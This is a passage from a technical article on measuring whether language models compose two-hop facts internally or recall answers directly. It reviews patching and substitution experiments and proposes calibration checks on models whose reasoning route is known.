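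As a control, the same study inserted an unrelated entity's hidden state into the edited Qwen2.5 model. Accuracy was at most 20%, whereas inserting the new bridge entity's state raised it from 21–28% to 54–55%. A similar control for the gradient test would be to strengthen California in the Dallas run and check whether the answer still moves towards the one-hop answer for Texas. If it did on 60% of prompts, a frequency of 0.64 for Texas would mean very little. A randomly initialised model can't reveal this kind of bias, because it has not learned that California and Texas are both states with capitals.

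### Newer models

*Through a Compressed Lens* measured both scores in Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 before and after compressing the models by storing their weights at lower precision. The effects varied by layer and model. In Llama 3 8B, compression lowered both scores in early layers and raised them well above the original model's in deeper layers. The study reports only the differences between compressed and original models, so it gives no second-hop frequency to compare with LLaMA-2's 0.64.

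Accuracy has risen since LLaMA-2. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions without writing out any steps, and Claude Opus 4 answered 31%. One question asked which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. A model is unlikely to have learned a direct link between Tesla and the answer, radon, so success on questions like this suggests composition. These results make it risky to assume that the flat second-hop frequency in LLaMA-2 reflects a lasting limit of transformers, a possibility Yang and colleagues raised.

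### Are the figures a lower bound?

Yang and colleagues say the effects they found might be a lower bound on the model's ability to do latent two-hop reasoning, mainly because the test covers only one layer and one token position at a time. A real compositional route probably spreads over several layers and positions, and the effect of the first hop may carry over into layers that the test treats separately. The model may also retrieve the same fact in more than one way. The "Texas" example above adds another reason, since a step that also promotes the bridge's name can make a composed answer look like a failure.

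These are good reasons to think that the test misses some composition. But the scores are a lower bound only if the test also doesn't overcount, and the case for that is weak. The raw frequencies include chance successes, and each is the highest value across all layers. A step that only makes the model more confident, or makes it repeat the bridge's name, can count as a success. A simple association between Dallas and Texas is enough to pass the first-hop test.

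The gradient test also shares a weakness with the swaps that add a new bridge entity. A positive gradient suggests that the model can make some use of a stronger representation of Texas, but not that the representation already present affected the original answer.

The chance-corrected figure of 28% is more cautious than 64%, but it isn't a lower bound either, because the correction removes only results due to chance. It still counts prompts where the model responds reliably for the wrong reason.

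## Tests on models and questions whose route is known

Nobody knows the compositional route's true share on the Dallas question, so nobody can tell whether a measured share is right. Researchers can instead try a method on models and questions where the training data largely settles the route. A sound measure should pass three checks:

1. It reads near 0 when the model has no compositional route for the question.
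2. It reads near 1 when the model has no direct route.
3. It reads the right value when the model uses both routes in known proportions.

The model must answer the questions correctly, since otherwise there is no correct answer to attribute to either route. The third check catches errors that the first two miss. For example, the rate at which a swap flips the answer can pass the first two checks, but it was 100% in the earlier example of a model with a compositional share of 60%.

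The first two checks also allow a correction. If a method reads z on answers known to be direct and u on answers known to be composed, then a raw reading m becomes

corrected share = (m − z) / (u − z).

If z = 0.1 and u = 0.8, for example, a raw reading of 0.45 on the Dallas question becomes 0.5. This assumes that the reading rises linearly with the true share, which only the third check can test.

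### Planting a mixture

Suppose a model answers a set of invented questions only by composing, which gives the right answer a lead of c points. A researcher could add a module that recognises each question and adds d points to that lead after the final rescaling. The true compositional share is then c/(c + d), so with c = 6 and d = 2 a good method should give 75%. The researcher can confirm c by turning the module off, without changing the bridge entity.

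This is an easy test, because the planted route never passes through the hidden states that the methods alter. A harder test would put the direct route into the model's weights with a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of trained weight changes that a researcher can apply fully, partly or not at all. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained separate adapters on three kinds of false facts, which link a person to a spouse, the spouse to a home city, and the person directly to the city. The third adapter would plant a direct route in a model that doesn't store the person-to-spouse and spouse-to-city facts.

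However, the first two adapters don't supply the compositional route. When Chen and colleagues combined them, accuracy on the two-hop questions stayed below 10%. Their analysis of a one-layer model predicts this low accuracy, because adding the adapters in that model produces a blend of single-hop answers. The compositional route would therefore have to come from a model that already composes.

None of the two-hop experiments described here gives a model a known mixture of composition and direct recall and then measures that mixture. The fine-tuning used to check the Attribute Rate Ratio comes close because it encouraged a direct route, but the strength of that route was unknown. The evidence so far mainly concerns the first two checks.

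### A model that changes route during training

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on random facts. In the main experiment, 2,000 entities each had 20 relations, for a total of 40,000 facts. The training data stated each fact on its own. It also included about 274,000 two-hop questions built from 95% of the facts, or 7.2 questions for each of those facts. The other 5%, called isolated facts here, never appeared in a two-hop question.

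The researchers withheld some two-hop questions built from the 95%, and every question built from isolated facts. The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy on the first withheld group was then at most 9.2%. That accuracy became nearly perfect with about 50 times as much training, a late generalisation known as grokking. Accuracy on questions built from isolated facts was still zero after 2 million steps.

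Wang and colleagues propose that the model learns to compose because composing takes less storage. A model that memorises must store every single-hop fact and every two-hop answer, about 314,000 items here. A model that composes stores the single-hop facts in its lower layers and a second copy in its upper layers for use as second hops, at most 80,000 items in total. Training penalises large weights and so gradually favours the solution that needs less storage. This explanation also accounts for the failure on isolated facts, since nothing in training pushed the model to copy them into its upper layers.

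To follow the change, the researchers examined 300 training questions in a similar model. Each question is a sequence of three tokens (an entity, a first relation and a second relation), and the bridge entity forms at the first relation. They replaced the layer-5 state at that token with the state from a run with a different first relation, and counted how often the top answer changed. The effect was very weak when grokking began and grew greatly during it, although the logit lens showed the bridge entity strongly throughout. Patching at layer 5 therefore appears to pass the first check, which decoding fails.

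Two details weaken this result as a calibration. The claim that the early model memorised its answers rests partly on the weak patching effect itself, so the low accuracy on withheld questions is better evidence. All 300 questions were also in the training data, so the late model could still have memorised their answers. Withheld questions that the late model answers correctly would suit the second check better, because no training example stated their answers.

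Checkpoints from the middle of training presumably contain both routes in unknown proportions, but a good measure should at least rise as withheld accuracy rises. The patching effects changed smoothly and in one direction.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, used a stricter test on a similar model. Their donor and recipient questions differ in their entities and relations at both hops. A patch counts as a success only if the model outputs the answer that the recipient's second relation gives for the donor's bridge entity, so a donor state that already contains its own answer can't produce a false success. In the memorisation phase, patches almost never succeeded, even though the logit lens found the bridge entity in 92.1% of cases. Once the model had begun to generalise, patches succeeded mainly in the middle layers at the first relation.

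In another experiment, Ye and colleagues kept certain facts from serving as the second hop in any training question. The model then failed every withheld question that needed one of those facts as its second hop, even when it had used the same fact as a first hop. In the Dallas example, a model might compose "Austin" but be unable to use "the capital of California is Sacramento" as a second hop. Replacing Texas with California would then fail, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model had recalled "Austin" directly. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing replacements whose own two-hop questions the model answers correctly.

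They also found that a model can learn to compose from two-hop questions alone, without seeing the single facts stated. Studies usually keep only questions for which the model knows both single facts, and this filter could discard some composed answers.

### Replacing an entity with itself

The negligible success in the memorisation phase has another possible explanation. An early model might represent Texas differently after reading about Dallas than after reading about Houston. Moving an internal state from one question to another would then fail even if the model were composing.

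*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, from August 2026, tests this by replacing the bridge entity's representation with one of the same entity from another context. For the Dallas question, the replacement would be the representation of Texas from "the state containing Houston is". If the model composes and its representations of Texas are interchangeable, it should still answer "Austin". If the answer changes, a failed swap to California can't show which route the model used, because swapping one representation of Texas for another fails too.

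The experiment used the same kind of model and data as Wang and colleagues. It inserted layer-5 states from single facts that led to the right bridge entity into two-hop training questions and measured how often the answer stayed the same. This rate was low early in training. It rose first for states from facts that the training data had used in two-hop questions, at the same time as accuracy on withheld combinations of those facts. It rose later for states from isolated facts, along with accuracy on questions that begin with an isolated fact.

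An answer could also stay the same after patching because the model ignores the patched position. Replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy, which is evidence against this, although noise can also disrupt the model more generally. Better evidence comes from a separate experiment on the finished model, where blocking attention from the second relation's position to the first's in layers 6 to 8 cut two-hop accuracy to nearly zero. Blocking it in lower layers had almost no effect.

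The early failures could mean that the model represented each entity differently in each context. They could also occur if a memorised route read the original entity and relation from the same vector, because the patch would remove both. In either case, the answer depended on something in the vector other than an interchangeable bridge entity.

The size of that dependence can help correct the measured effect of a whole-state swap. Suppose swapping in California lowers Austin's lead by 9 points, and swapping in Texas from another question lowers it by 2. If the effects add and the stray information from both donors is equally disruptive, about 7 of the 9 points come from changing the bridge entity.

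### Questions with up to four hops

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer models on facts about invented people linked by relations such as "instructor". The larger of their two datasets has 500 people and 20 relations. The training text stated each fact individually and included a sample of two-, three- or four-hop questions. The table shows the smallest samples they tried that gave more than 80% accuracy on withheld questions.

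| Hops | Possible questions | Questions in training | Accuracy on withheld questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 94.6% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100% |

With 1 million four-hop questions in training, accuracy was only 6.3%. Training seems to require so much data mainly because there are so many possible combinations of relations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, 20,000 four-hop questions were enough.

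They then patched the successful four-hop model on 3,000 held-out questions. At each layer, they replaced the final token's state with the state from a question that differed in only one of the chain's four entities, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. Changing the first entity had the most effect in layer 1 and little in higher layers. Changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and the later entities followed the same pattern.

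This is strong evidence that the model works through the chain in order. It also shows how a method could fail the second check. The answer depends on the first entity, but patching for it a few layers too late gives a value close to 0, because by then the state holds the second entity, which is the same in both runs.

### Correct answers without composition

The first check needs a model that answers two-hop questions correctly without composing. Many studies of failed composition don't provide such a model, because their models get the questions wrong.

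*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, June 2026) reports a study that contains both situations. The researchers generated biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes, a friend and an enemy, and split the people into two groups of 50,000 with no links between the groups. The pretraining text gave single facts about everyone. For only one group, the exposed group, it could also include two-hop statements such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford". The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about three-quarters of the exposed group.

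Small GPT-2 models correctly answered up to 76% of two-hop questions about the remaining quarter of the exposed group. For the other 50,000 people, they correctly answered up to 97% of single-fact questions but only 1–2% of two-hop questions, which is about chance. None of the nine ways of adding to the pretraining text changed that. When a model could state both single facts about people in this group, it composed them in 0% of cases.

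The exposed group is more useful for calibration, because its correct answers may well be directly recalled. The pretraining text had stated the two-hop facts, and the models stayed near chance on three-hop questions. In the condition that gave 76% accuracy overall, accuracy was 60% on questions where the model got both single facts right. If the two figures are comparable, knowing both facts did not seem to help, which is hard to explain if the models were composing. Karmim and colleagues also suggest that the models learned associations about particular people instead of a reusable way to compose. A bridge swap should therefore score near 0 on these questions, and a high score would be evidence against the method.

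*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* describes a similar case in larger pretrained models. Mikita Balesni and colleagues invented 693 chains, each leading from a person to a spouse and then to the spouse's birth city. They fine-tuned models on the single facts of every chain and on the two-hop questions for 450 of them. The models could answer the two-hop questions for the other 243 after writing out the steps, but their immediate answers were no better than chance. In the two models where the researchers could measure the loss, it was nearly the same on the correct answers as on randomly shuffled ones.

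Training on the 450 chains did not teach the models to compose the other 243, so any correct answers to the 450 are probably memorised. The same study also provides questions for the second check. After learning that an invented person, Kevin, has Python as his favourite programming language, a model could often name the language's creator, although no text had linked Kevin to that creator. A researcher could run the same swap on both kinds of question in one model and compare the results.

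Balesni and colleagues also tried two ways to make the models compose. First, they trained the first-hop facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second-hop facts into layers 12 to 24. If the order of storage had been the only obstacle, models with facts scattered at random should already have succeeded about half the time. Second, they added a training reward for representing the bridge entity in a middle layer at the end of the entity's description. Neither method made the models compose. A test that infers composition from a readable bridge entity could easily give a false positive on a model trained with the second method.

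### Real questions without a known link

For real facts, the closest equivalent to the second check is a question whose first and last entities never appear together in the training text. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) searched about 4.8 billion documents for *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* and removed any question whose two entities appeared in the same document. The 7,232 questions that remained, out of roughly 100,000, form the SOCRATES dataset. The filter matters because the two entities appeared together for 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset about celebrities.

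The study tested 41 models. It counted only questions for which a model could give both single facts, and dropped those that the model could still answer with the first entity missing. The table gives the percentage of the remaining questions that two of the best models answered correctly without writing out steps.

| Bridge entity | Questions in dataset | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
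| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The totals are low mostly because 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a given person was born. The other 91 questions, with cities or universities as bridges, are too few for a useful comparison. The models tested are from 2024, and newer ones do better on two-hop questions in general.

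These percentages measure accuracy, so they don't show what share of answers comes from each route. The questions useful for calibration are those a model answers correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 434 correctly and GPT-4o answered 438. If there is no direct route to these answers, the substitution measure should be close to 1 on them. Testing this requires a model whose internals researchers can access.

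A shortcut could still survive in several ways:

- The developers of most of these models don't publish their training data. The two entities may appear together in text outside the 4.8 billion documents, or under names the search didn't cover. Yang and colleagues repeated the check with Google Search, and the high scores for certain types of question persisted.
- Some models may have trained on synthetic text generated from the same database of facts as the questions. The researchers think this unlikely, given the low scores overall.
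- The model may link the entities through something other than the bridge. The name of a Finnish university, for instance, could suggest the Finnish language and so the Finnish anthem, without any representation of Finland as the country. The researchers removed questions where the name gives the country away, but weaker cues could remain.

The last possibility might contribute to the gap between countries and years, since it is hard to guess an exact birth year from a person's name. The researchers suggest that facts about countries appear together, or already combined, more often in training data. They also found that Mistral 7B represented the bridge entity more often when it was a country, which supports real composition but doesn't establish that the model used that representation.

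The first problem doesn't arise with OLMo 7B, because all its training data is public, in the order the model was trained on it. Of 110 questions for which the model could recall both facts at some point in training and a correct answer was unlikely to be a guess, it answered 13 correctly at some point. For 12 of those, it learned the single facts before the two-hop answer. No training sequence contained both the first entity and the answer. These are the clearest examples of composed answers in these studies, but 13 questions are too few to calibrate a method precisely.

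### From small models to large ones

A method's failure on a small model is more informative than its success. If the method reports composition where a small model has memorised its answers, there is little reason to trust it on a large one. A pass shows only that the method can work when every entity is a single token, the facts are random, and the bridge entity forms in a predictable place.

Even the token position where the bridge entity is found differs between small models. It is the first relation's position in the three-token questions, but the final token in Yao and colleagues' English questions, where patching the tokens between the person's name and the final token had no noticeable effect. In pretrained models, Biran and colleagues could often read the bridge entity at the end of its description. Layer 5 therefore can't be assumed to suit another model.

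Large pretrained models learn real facts from many different texts, may retrieve the same fact at several depths, and can compensate for damage. They may also get from Dallas to Austin by loose association, which is unlikely with random facts. Passing all three checks in a small model therefore doesn't show how much these complications distort a reading in a large one.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* found that sharing weights between the lower and upper layers helps models use isolated facts as second hops, both with invented symbols and on natural-language questions built from real facts. But those models were trained for the purpose, so the result is of little help in measuring the shares of composed and directly recalled answers in a general-purpose model.

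It is better to calibrate on the large model under study, using memorised chains for the first check and questions that combine one invented fact with one real fact for the second. But fine-tuned facts may behave differently from facts learned in pretraining. Balesni and colleagues warn that artificial set-ups can produce spurious failures, and their models' failure to combine two invented facts may be an example. SOCRATES questions provide a second comparison with ordinary facts. If a swap scores 0.8 on the Kevin questions and 0.5 on correctly answered SOCRATES questions, the correction for the Dallas question is uncertain by at least the difference between those scores.
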